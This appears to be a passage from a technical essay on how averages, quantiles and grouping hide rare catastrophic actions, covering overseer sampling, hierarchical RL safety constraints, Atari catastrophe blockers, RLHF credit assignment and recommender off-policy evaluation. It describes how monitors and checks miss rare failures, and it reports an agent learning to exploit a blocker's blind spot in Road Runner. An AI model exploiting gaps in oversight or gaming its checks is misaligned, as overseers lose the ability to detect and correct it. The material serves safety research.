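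### How many uses an overseer must check

If uses are independent, the chance that $n$ of them include no disaster is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the overseer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If one use in 10,000 ends in disaster, a checker must examine 29,956 uses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one disaster, which is the earlier figure of about 30,000. Checking 10,000 uses gives only a 63% chance. If the rate is 1%, 299 checks are enough for a 95% chance. These numbers assume that the checker recognises any disaster it sees.

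Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester tries 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark, to find out whether a model's rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000 or half that. A clean result is 97% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is hardly evidence for the lower rate. A single harmful answer is nearly twice as likely at the higher rate. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a harmful answer, because some harm was to be expected at either rate. A clean record can therefore support claims about fairly common harms, but it offers almost no support for claims about rare ones.

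*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if a billion people run agents continuously.

Small samples also distort the average. The true mean of the dangerous group is 2, but a sample of 1,000 uses has an average of about 1, 11, 21 and so on, because each disaster adds 10. In 90% of such samples, the average is exactly 1. Estimating CVaR from the same sample doesn't help, because the worst 0.01% of 1,000 uses is a tenth of one use. The estimate is therefore the largest cost in the sample, and in 90% of samples that cost is also 1. Mulumudi and colleagues prove a related limit for costs with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are relatively likely. Even when one option clearly has the lowest true CVaR, there is a small but unavoidable probability that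 a single observation makes another option look better.

### Means, quantiles and maxima

Suppose the overseer has enough data to know the individual costs. The summaries then have these values:

| Summary of individual costs | Disaster in 1 of 10,000 uses | Disaster in 1 of 100 uses | Every use costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 101 | 3 |
| 99.9% quantile | 1 | 10,000 | 3 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 101 | 10,000 | 3 |
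| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Maximum | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 |

The 99.9% quantile, also called the value at risk at a fraction of 0.1%, is the cost that 99.9% of uses don't exceed. It produces few false alarms because up to one record in 1,000 can be wrong without affecting it. For the same reason, it misses the disaster until the disaster makes up more than 0.1% of uses. As *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) points out, it also ignores the size of everything beyond the threshold, so it would still be 1 if the disaster cost ten million.

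Averaging the dangerous group lowers its CVaR but raises its 99.9% quantile from 1 to 2, because quantiles are not consistent with convex order. Blier-Wong and Lauzier describe how an insurer that has to keep a quantile of its losses below a limit does best to buy cover for moderate losses and leave the largest ones uncovered. Training a system to keep a quantile low would likewise reward it for replacing frequent moderate harms with rare extreme ones.

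The maximum reaches 10,000 as soon as the data include one disaster. Grouping preserves it if we record the largest cost in each group, because the largest of those records is the overall maximum, however coarse the groups are. This needs only one extra number per group. An average can't replace the maximum, even for checking whether any cost exceeds a fixed limit. Blier-Wong and Lauzier prove that if no individual cost exceeds a limit, then no average does either. But the converse is false, since a group with an average of 2 can still include a cost of 10,000.

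A single error can distort the maximum. Suppose that in a harmless group one record in 10,000 has a misplaced decimal point that turns a cost of 1 into 10,000. An overseer who checks 30,000 records then has a 95% chance of a false alarm, the same as the chance of finding a real disaster in the dangerous group. Errors of judgement also cause false alarms. A checker who wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless uses will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 checks of the dangerous group, which will include about three real disasters. The maximum also doesn't distinguish a disaster that happens once in 10,000 uses from one that happens once in 100. It is therefore more useful for deciding which records to look at than for scoring the whole group.

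An alarm based on the mean produces a different kind of false alarm, going off for harmless groups with a high average. More data can also make it worse at catching disasters. Suppose the alarm goes off when a batch's average exceeds 3. In a batch of 1,000 uses, one disaster raises the average to 11 and triggers the alarm, which happens in about 10% of batches. In a batch of a million uses, the average settles close to 2, so the alarm almost never goes off even though the batch contains about 100 disasters. Smaller batches avoid this but make the alarm more sensitive to a single faulty record.

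### Checking suspected actions more often

An overseer who checks actions in proportion to how often they are used spends nearly all the effort on harmless ones. If the overseer can list the actions and test them safely, for example in a simulator, testing each of the 100 once will find the disastrous one. Even drawing actions at random from the list raises the disastrous action's share of the checks to 1%, which cuts the number of checks needed from 29,956 to 299. Both methods work because the action is disastrous every time. The antibiotic that kills one patient in 10,000 would usually pass such a test, so the overseer would also have to pick out susceptible patients.

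If the list is too long, the overseer can concentrate on suspected cases and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Each checked case $i$ receives a weight $w_i$, which is its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability of being checked. The estimated failure rate from $N$ checks is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the disastrous action makes up 1% of the checks instead of 0.01%, every sighting counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is then still one in 10,000 on average, but the overseer sees 100 times as many failures.

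In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found rare failures in far fewer episodes by choosing starting positions by predicted risk instead of at random. They trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing, and the typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, so the researchers used training records to teach a neural network to predict which starting positions lead to falls. They then drew many starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. In the median case, the search took 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For a simulated car, it took 198 times fewer episodes.

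The method works only if the early versions fail in ways similar to the final one, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also identifies choosing where to sample as the main difficulty. The ideal is to sample only failures, but that requires knowing where they are.

Suspecting the wrong actions can make a disastrous one harder to find. Suppose an overseer devotes half of all checks to ten suspected actions, chosen equally often, and the other half to uses drawn at their ordinary frequency. The overseer needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding the disastrous action if it is among the ten, but about 60,000 if it isn't, twice as many as if all checks were drawn at ordinary frequency. An overseer who checked only the ten suspected actions would never find a disastrous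 action outside them, and would estimate a failure rate of zero no matter how many checks they made.

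## Rewards and safety constraints applied to skills and sequences

An agent that learns from reward also summarises each group of actions, or option, such as a routine for crossing a room. It stores an estimate of each option's expected reward and uses the options with the highest estimates. Whether it learns to avoid a dangerous action therefore depends on how the penalty for that action affects the estimate.

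### How a learner values an option

Suppose an option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps and ends in state $s'$. The high-level policy receives one number for the whole run, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k$$

It then moves its old estimate $Q(s,o)$ part of the way towards the new evidence:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \eta\left[R + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

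The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves, and the term with the maximum is the value of continuing with the best option from $s'$. A penalty in the middle of the run counts in full, but the high-level policy receives no information about which step caused it.

The estimate tends towards an average over runs, so even a perfect estimate can favour a dangerous option, as with the group of 100 actions. Suppose a shortcut takes ten steps, each with a penalty of 1, and one run in 10,000 includes an accident that adds a penalty of 10,000. Without discounting, the shortcut's average total penalty is 11, so it looks better than a detour whose total penalty is always 12.

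Estimates can be worse in practice. Suppose the agent estimates the shortcut's value at −10 because it has never had an accident there, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The first accident lowers the estimate to −1,010. Each run without an accident then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to −10, so after 59 such runs the shortcut looks better than the detour again. The agent can make those runs because learning agents deliberately try options that look worse.

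### A safe subgoal and an unsafe route

In many hierarchical systems, the high-level policy chooses a subgoal, a place to reach within the next few steps, and a low-level policy chooses the movements. Suppose a warehouse robot must reach a shelf 10 steps away. The starting point and the shelf are both outside an area reserved for people, but four steps of the straight route cross it. A route around the area takes 14 steps.

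Let $c(s)$ be 1 inside the forbidden area and 0 elsewhere. A constraint that the robot checks only at subgoals uses $c(s_k)$, the cost of the final state, which is 0 on both routes. A cost summed at every step is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{k} c(s_t),$$

which is 4 on the straight route and 0 on the detour.

| Low-level behaviour | Cost at the subgoal | Average summed cost | Highest summed cost in one run |
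|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always crosses the area | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Crosses once in 10,000 runs | 0 | 0.0004 | 4 |

Summing $c$ at every step detects a robot that always crosses the area, but a limit on the average would still allow a robot that rarely crosses it. The sum also depends on how $c$ is defined. If $c$ is 1 for every step in the area, driving past a person adds as much to the sum as hitting one.

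Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested enforcing safety only at the high level. Their simulated ant-like robot had to walk through a maze without coming too close to the walls. Choosing safe subgoals reduced violations substantially, but they varied more than in the full system because the robot could still break the constraint on the way to a safe subgoal. The low-level policy's reward encouraged this because it was the negative distance to the subgoal, which favours the most direct route.

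### Bonuses based on a simplified map

Agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers often add bonuses for progress. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping, which gives each state a potential $\Phi$ and adds this bonus to the reward:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, take the potential from a simplified model. Let $\phi(s)$ be the abstract state that contains $s$, such as a room, and let $\bar V^*$ be the value of each abstract state under the best policy in the simplified model. The potential is then $\Phi(s) = \bar V^*(\phi(s))$. For any action that takes the agent from room $X$ to room $Y$, the bonus is

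$$F = \gamma\,\bar V^*(Y) - \bar V^*(X).$$

The action doesn't appear in this expression. If the hall has a value of 10, the kitchen has a value of 12 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the bonus for getting from the hall to the kitchen is $11.4 - 10 = 1.4$. A robot receives this bonus whether it goes through an open doorway or crashes through a glass door.

The bonus doesn't hide a penalty either. If the underlying reward is −10,000 for breaking the glass and 0 for using the doorway, the shaped rewards are −9,998.6 and 1.4, which still differ by exactly 10,000. If the designer forgot to penalise broken glass, the difference is zero before and after shaping. The tasks in Cipollone and colleagues' analysis have no such penalty by design, since their only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

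A potential defined on abstract states can still steer an agent away from a whole room if the simplified model gives that room a low value. But the potential can't distinguish a safe way of crossing the room from a dangerous one.

Shaping can also favour shorter routes. Over an episode of $n$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. Setting the potential to zero in the final state makes this total the same for every route from a given start, so the best policy doesn't change. Cipollone and colleagues keep the final potential because it guides exploration more strongly. With a final potential of 12, the first term adds 7.2 to a 10-step route and 5.9 to a 14-step route. If the shorter route is the dangerous one, shaping gives it an advantage of 1.3, which matters only if the penalty is missing or very small.

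One way to recover the best policy for the original task is to train two learners on the same experience. One receives the bonuses and chooses the actions during training, while the other learns from the original rewards and supplies the final policy. This keeps the bonuses from biasing the final policy, but the agent still takes the biased learner's risks during training.

### Large penalties for single actions

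*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents in three Atari games never completely stopped choosing dangerous primitive actions, even when each one carried a large penalty. Grouping actions is therefore not the only reason penalties can fail to prevent dangerous behaviour.

The researchers defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched the game and blocked every catastrophic action. After that, some agents received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile.

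These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, which caused more than 10,000 in each game. But their catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading towards zero in any game.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted catastrophes while a program blocked them. The agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode when it kept learning and its choices included some randomness. Removing only the randomness raised the rate to 0.079, while switching off only the learning lowered it to 0.003. With both off, the rate was zero.

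This points to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a neural network has learned. An agent that avoids catastrophes stops getting examples of them, but its network keeps changing as it trains on everything else. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It had to cause another catastrophe to relearn how bad the outcome was.

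The penalties applied to individual actions, so grouping did not cause the dangerous behaviour. A system may therefore still take rare dangerous actions after its groups are removed, even if the reward accounts for every one of them.

In Space Invaders, the penalty disappeared for a different reason. The learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, a common way to keep training stable. With clipping, a disaster with a penalty of 10,000 counts the same as a mistake with a penalty of 1.

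Penalties worked better in a simpler game. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to catch falling objects and gave it a large negative reward whenever its paddle exceeded a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, it performed about as well as an agent trained with a program that blocked speeding. However, its total return over all of training was about five times worse, because it had learned about the limit by breaking it.

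### Blocking the action

The program that enforced the speed limit is an example of action pruning, which removes actions in particular states. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with an agent in a grid that contains lava pits. When the agent tries to step into the lava, a person or program blocks the action and the agent stays where it is. It receives a reward no higher than the reward for falling in, so it learns to avoid the action without ever falling in. The program stores each blocked combination of state and action, so in a small grid the person can leave once the list is complete.

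Pruning makes the probability of the bad action zero. It can block the action within an option while leaving the option available, so the robot can still cross the room but not through the lava. Pruning can also speed up learning. In a simulated taxi task, blocking attempts to drop passengers at the wrong place greatly reduced the number of situations the agent had to explore.

The person only needs approximate action values. If their estimates $Q_H(s,a)$ are within $\beta$ of the true values $Q^*(s,a)$ for all states and actions, the rule is to prune any action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate in that state.

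1. The best action's estimate is at most $\beta$ too low, and any other action's estimate is at most $\beta$ too high. The best action can therefore appear at most $2\beta$ worse than another, so the rule never prunes it.
2. A bad action survives only if its estimate is within $2\beta$ of the highest. Allowing for an error of $\beta$ in each of the two estimates, its true value is at most $4\beta$ below that of the best action.

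Abel and colleagues state the $4\beta$ limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single mistake followed by optimal actions. An agent that makes such a mistake at every step can lose up to $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $80\beta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.95.

The rule also needs a worst-case limit, $\beta$, on the person's errors. In the group of 100 actions, someone who assumes that every action has a cost of 1 is wrong by 9,999 about the disastrous one. A correct $\beta$ is therefore at least 9,999, and the rule would not prune that action. The rule wouldn't prune it if the person underestimated $\beta$ either, because its estimated cost is the same as the others'.

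In games with too many states to list, Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions. This automatic blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where there are more ways to die, it reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

In Road Runner, the agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because it could then repeat part of the first level, where points are easy to get. An early version of the blocker failed to detect the danger when the agent waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to exploit this, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

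Collecting the training data also takes longer as catastrophes become rarer. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, the blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe. That comes to a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid most catastrophes would have produced one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

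### Keeping costs visible below the top level

A designer can also try to make the skills themselves safe by training them only on recordings of safe behaviour. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) found in *SAFER* that a network trained this way can assign a high probability to unsafe actions, because its training data contains no examples of what to avoid.

The researchers tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift objects out of boxes without touching the sides. Across six tasks of 50,000 steps each, an arm using skills from an earlier method called PARROT, which learns only from good examples, touched the boxes about 10,500 times. An arm that learned without any skills touched them about 9,700 times. The researchers' own method learned from both safe and unsafe examples, making the safe ones more likely and the unsafe ones less likely. An arm using this method touched the boxes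 about 2,800 times and succeeded more often in every task. Violations were still common in some tasks, occurring in 3.4% of steps in the fifth, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare actions.

*Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) instead passes cost information up to the level that plans the route. Its system, CoSHRL, first trains a low-level policy to travel between nearby points. This policy doesn't try to avoid hazards, but a network learns the distribution of its costs on each short segment, rather than only the average. A search program then joins segments into a route. It combines their cost distributions as it goes and rejects any segment that would bring the CVaR of the total above a limit. Users can change the limit without retraining the low-level policy.

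In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a maze with two hazardous areas. Every step in a hazard cost 0, 1 or 2 at random, and the CVaR limit was 10. Lu and colleagues ran each version 100 times and compared them with SORB, an earlier planner that doesn't limit costs:

| Planner | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of runs | Runs costing more than 10 | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
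| CoSHRL, limit on the worst 90% | 7.90 | 14.67 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, limit on the worst 50% | 6.68 | 13.22 | 11% | 48.6 |
| CoSHRL, limit on the worst 10% | 6.47 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SORB, no limit | 8.06 | 15.14 | 30.5% | 53.0 |

Focusing on the worst 10% of runs more than halved the share of high-cost runs compared with the loosest setting, while lengthening the path by less than 2%. But the worst 10% still had an average cost of 12.11, about a fifth above the limit. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the network storing costs as probabilities over a fixed list of values, which cuts off the long tail.

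Cutting off the tail would distort the CVaR much more for the group of 100 actions. The true CVaR of the worst 10% of uses is about 11. If the network's highest value were 20, it would record the disaster of 10,000 as 20, and the estimated CVaR would drop to 1.02.

The program can also hide risk when it combines segments, because it treats their costs as independent. Suppose each of two segments has a 10% chance of costing 10 and otherwise costs nothing. If the costs are independent, the CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 11. If the same wet floor causes both costs, they occur together and the CVaR is 20.

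ITES, the system in Gorbov and colleagues' maze experiment, checks safety at both levels. A network estimates whether each proposed subgoal is safe, and the high-level policy learns to predict future costs from the costs summed over every step between subgoals. The low-level policy trains with a world model, a network that predicts the next state. ITES uses this model to simulate a random number of steps towards the subgoal and penalises the policy if the resulting state looks unsafe.

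In a C-shaped maze, the robot reached its goal in 88% of episodes, with an average cost of 15.2 against a limit of 25. In a W-shaped maze, it succeeded in 35% of episodes, with a cost of 183 against a limit of 200. A robot arm pushing an object succeeded in 42% of episodes, with a cost of 12.8 against a limit of 25. SafeDreamer, a leading method without a hierarchy, never succeeded in any of the three tasks. Its costs were lower in two of them, but Gorbov and colleagues note that such methods often keep costs low by making the robot stay still.

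Like most work on constrained reinforcement learning, these tests limited the average cost. In the C-shaped maze, the standard deviation was 17.3, so a cost one standard deviation above the average would be 32.5, well over the limit. Each unsafe step added exactly 1 to the cost, so no single action could be far worse than the rest. Even though these hazards were common, the safety network recognised only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states after 30,000 random steps.

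### Rewards for tokens, phrases and whole responses

A language model chooses one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, so each token is a primitive action and a response is a long sequence of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

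The reward model usually gives one score for the whole response, and the training algorithm assigns that score to the last token. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that this score influences the updates for all the tokens and so does little to distinguish between them. Suppose a response has nine good sentences worth 1 each and one harmful sentence worth −5, for a total score of 4. If similar responses usually score 2, training makes the whole response more likely, including the harmful sentence. A version without that sentence would score 9 and be reinforced more strongly, but the model learns to leave the sentence out only if it produces both versions often enough for training to compare their scores.

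Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared a reward for the whole response with one for each sentence. They used an automatic toxicity score between 0 and 1. The reward for a sentence was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity after it:

$$r_j = \text{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - \text{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

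When the sentence rewards are added up over a response, all the scores cancel except the first and last, as in potential-based shaping. Both rewards therefore favour the same responses, but the sentence reward also shows where in the response the toxicity arose. The researchers sampled four responses to each test prompt and recorded the score of the most toxic one. The average of these scores was 0.192 for the original GPT-2 model, 0.130 after training with one reward per response and 0.081 after training with one reward per sentence. The model trained with sentence rewards also produced more fluent text.

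Smaller units are harder for people to judge. When Wu and colleagues asked pairs of people to mark errors in longer answers, each pair rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the researchers used whole sentences as the unit for factual errors.

Grouping tokens can improve training too. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treated short phrases of tokens as options. The model still chose one token at a time, but the training algorithm added up the rewards within each phrase and estimated values once per phrase. If 1,000 tokens are grouped into phrases of five, the algorithm divides credit among 200 decisions instead of 1,000.

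On a summarisation task, the phrase method reached the same reward scores 1.7 to 2 times faster than token-level training. Human judges preferred its summaries in 74% of comparisons for a model with 2 billion parameters and 69% for one with 7 billion. On programming problems, the larger model's success rate on the first attempt rose from 7.0% to 9.5%. The best phrase length depended on the task and the measure. For summaries, the reward model gave the highest scores when the entire response counted as one action, while phrases of five tokens did best when GPT-4 was the judge.

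*TLCR* (2024) reports that rewarding individual tokens worked better than giving one reward per response. The researchers asked GPT-4 to improve poor responses with as few edits as possible, then trained a network to recognise the kinds of tokens that GPT-4 had added or removed. This network gave every token a reward between −1 and 1. A model trained with these rewards scored 5.04 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 4.68 for one trained with a single reward per response. However, without negative rewards, the model wrote longer responses to collect more positive ones, and without positive rewards it wrote shorter ones.

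These results are compatible because the two experiments changed different things. Chai and colleagues kept the single score from the reward model and grouped the tokens that shared credit for it. The *TLCR* method gave the training algorithm new information about each token. A system could therefore use both, with rewards for individual tokens and value estimates for phrases.

None of these three experiments measured rare harm. Chai and colleagues came closest when they found fewer very low reward scores after phrase-level training, but those scores measured quality. Their human and GPT-4 evaluations used 50 examples per task, and on the dialogue task the judges rated only helpfulness. A harmful response would have to occur about 6% of the time for 50 examples to have a 95% chance of including one. Wu and colleagues' toxicity test is more sensitive to rare responses because it records the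 worst of four, but a highly toxic response that occurs once in 10,000 times would still raise their average by at most 0.0004. *TLCR* leaves a separate safety reward to future work.

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) notes that most methods for training models to write secure code still reward whole programs or responses, which works poorly for long sequences. The paper proposes rewarding the specific tokens that make code secure instead.

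*HarmThoughts* (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before they answer. On seven prompts, two models received different safety scores for their whole outputs. In two of the seven, the model with the safer score had a higher proportion of harmful reasoning steps, in one case 62.5% compared with 41.7%. A reward based on the safety scores would favour the more harmful reasoning in those two cases, though two cases are too few to show how common this is. Rewarding each step instead would require a reliable detector, and the paper's detectors were less accurate at distinguishing specific types of harmful behaviour than broad categories.

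## Recommender systems that choose or evaluate items by group

The operator of a shop or video service often has to judge a new recommendation policy from the old policy's logs alone, before any customer uses the new one. This is called off-policy evaluation. Each log entry records the context (what the system knew about the user), the item it showed and the resulting reward, such as a click. When there are millions of items, researchers often estimate the new policy's performance from groups of items, which can hide a rare bad item.

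### Why item-by-item estimates fail

The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, reweights the logged rewards:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \pi(a_i \mid x_i) \,/\, \pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old policy, $\pi$ is the new one, and record $i$ contains context $x_i$, item $a_i$ and reward $r_i$. The ratio $w_i$ is an importance sampling weight. If the new policy shows a film five times as often as the old one did, each logged reward for that film counts five times. The estimate is correct on average as long as the old policy had some chance of showing every item the new policy can show.

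When there are many items, the old policy gives most of them tiny probabilities. If the new policy favours some of these items, their weights become very large. In simulations by Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, the variance of the estimate grew more than 300-fold as the number of items rose from 10 to 5,000 with the amount of data fixed.

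Real logs can be just as bad, because recommenders mostly show the items they already rate highest. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (Betlei, 2026) examined logs from a large online shopping recommender. The logs' effective sample size was only about 0.3% of the actual number of records, so a million records were about as informative as 3,000 equally weighted ones.

These formulas also work with costs in place of rewards, so we can apply them to the group of 100 actions by treating the actions as items in a catalogue. Suppose the new policy raises the bad item's share of the group from 0.01% to 1%. The bad item's weight is then 100, and if the harmless items' shares all shrink in proportion, each harmless item has a weight of 0.99. The estimate averages 100.99, which is correct. But 90% of logs with 1,000 records contain no disaster and give an estimate of 0.99, which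 is far too low, while a log with one disaster gives about 1,001, which is far too high.

### Weighting clusters instead of items

Saito and Joachims proposed marginalized inverse propensity scoring (MIPS), which uses weights for features that items share, such as a film's genre. If each item belongs to one cluster, the estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{MIPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(c_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(c_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

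where $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of all the items in cluster $c$. The reward for one thriller now counts as evidence about every thriller, and the weights are much smaller because a whole genre is rarely improbable.

One of Saito and Joachims's examples has three items and three genres. The old policy never shows one item, but the new policy shows it 20% of the time. Weighting by item fails because the logs contain no data on that item, and another item has a weight of 4. Each item can belong to any genre with some probability, so all three genres appear in the logs and the largest genre weight is only 1.5.

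MIPS is correct on average if the old policy covers every cluster that the new one uses and if there is no direct effect:

$$a \perp r \mid x, c$$

This means that once we know the context and the cluster, the choice of item doesn't affect the reward. The items in a cluster must therefore be interchangeable, so the assumption rules out a dangerous tail action.

Saito and Joachims acknowledge that this assumption is hard to check from logs alone, and they recommend breaking it deliberately. MIPS had the smallest average error when they withheld four of the 20 features describing each item. Leaving out features introduced some bias but reduced the variance by more. The mean squared error of item weighting was 1.4 times that of MIPS with 10 items and about 12 times with 5,000.

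The new policy changes only the choice within the group of 100. If the group keeps the same total share, its weight is 1 and MIPS returns the average cost in the old logs, about 2. The true cost under the new policy is about 101.

The problem also affects systems that learn from such estimates. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) points out that a policy trained to maximise the MIPS estimate picks the group with the best average under the old policy, but gets no guidance on which item to pick within it. It would choose the group of 100 over a group whose items all cost 3, because the logged average for the group of 100 is 2. If it then picked an item from that group at random, its average cost would be 101.

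### Adding back the differences between items

Saito, Ren and Joachims (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling*, dropped the assumption that items in a cluster are interchangeable. They split the expected reward $q$ of an item into two parts:

$$q(x,a) = \underbrace{g(x,c)}_{\text{cluster effect}} + \underbrace{h(x,a)}_{\text{residual effect}}$$

For films, the cluster effect might be how much a user likes thrillers, and the residual effect how much better or worse this thriller is than others. Their estimator, OffCEM, uses cluster weights for the first part and a learned model $\hat f$ for the second:

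$$\hat V_{\text{OffCEM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{\frac{\pi(c_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(c_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat f(x_i,a_i)\big) + \hat f(x_i,\pi)\right\}$$

The last term is the model's average prediction for the items the new policy would show. The term before it corrects that prediction using the model's errors on the logged items.

The model only has to predict the differences in reward between items in the same cluster correctly, not the rewards themselves. This condition is called local correctness. In the group of 100, suppose the model predicts a cost of 0 for each harmless item and 9,999 for the bad one, so that every prediction is too low by 1. The average prediction under the new policy is 99.99, and the correction term adds back the missing 1, which gives the true cost of 100.99.

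When the model gets the differences wrong, Saito and colleagues prove that the estimate has this bias:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a<b} \pi_0(a \mid x,c)\,\pi_0(b \mid x,c)\,\big(\Delta_q - \Delta_{\hat f}\big)\big(\rho_b - \rho_a\big)\right]$$

The sum covers every pair of items in a cluster, and the average is over contexts and over the clusters that the new policy chooses. For each pair, the formula multiplies three factors:

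- The logging spread, $\pi_0(a \mid x,c)\,\pi_0(b \mid x,c)$, is the product of the two items' shares of the cluster under the old policy. It is close to zero if the old policy nearly always chose the same item.
- The model error, $\Delta_q - \Delta_{\hat f}$, is the true difference between the two items' expected rewards minus the difference that the model predicts.
- The policy shift, $\rho_b - \rho_a$, compares how the new policy changes the two items' shares. Each $\rho$ is an item's share of the cluster under the new policy divided by its share under the old one.

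Using cluster weights without a residual model amounts to setting $\hat f$ to zero. We can treat the 99 harmless items as a single item $a$, because they have the same cost and their shares shrink in proportion. With the bad item as $b$, the bias is

$$\underbrace{0.9999 \times 0.0001}_{\text{logging spread}} \times \underbrace{(1 - 10{,}000)}_{\text{model error}} \times \underbrace{(100 - 0.99)}_{\text{policy shift}} \approx -99,$$

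which is the gap between the estimate of 2 and the true cost of 101.

Saito and colleagues note that a small logging spread keeps the bias small even when the model is wrong. This helps little here, because the bad item's rarity makes the logging spread tiny but also makes the policy shift large, and the two effects cancel. The product of the spread and the shift is 0.0099, which is the increase in the bad item's share. The error therefore depends on how often the new policy will show the item and how bad the item is, however rare it used to be.

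A partly correct model removes part of the error. If it predicts a cost of 5,000 for the bad item and 1 for the rest, the bias falls to about −50. But the model has to learn these costs from the logs. Saito and colleagues recommend training it on pairs of items that the old policy showed in the same context, preferably from the same cluster. An item missing from the logs forms no pairs, so the model can only extrapolate its cost from similar items.

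### A group can be covered when the bad item is not

Cluster methods need the old policy to have chosen some items from each cluster, but not every item. Saito and colleagues present this as a strength. They found that OffCEM stays accurate under this condition. In a simulation where the old policy never showed 900 of the 1,000 items, OffCEM's mean squared error was less than half that of MIPS.

This can hide a rare bad item. If the old policy never showed the item, every logged cost in its cluster of 100 is 1. The cluster still has plenty of records and a weight of 1, so the estimate is 1 and the weights don't show the problem. A simple item-level check would show it, because the new policy raises the item's probability from zero to 1% and the logs contain no evidence about it. An analyst who has both policies' item probabilities can list all such items and have someone look at them before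 launch.

The evidence for OffCEM is strong, but it covers only average accuracy. With 4,000 items, OffCEM's mean squared error was 91% lower than MIPS's. It also beat its rivals on two real datasets with 3,956 and 30,938 possible labels, even though the researchers assigned the labels to clusters at random. But the rewards in those two tests were always 0 or 1, so no choice could be thousands of times worse than another.

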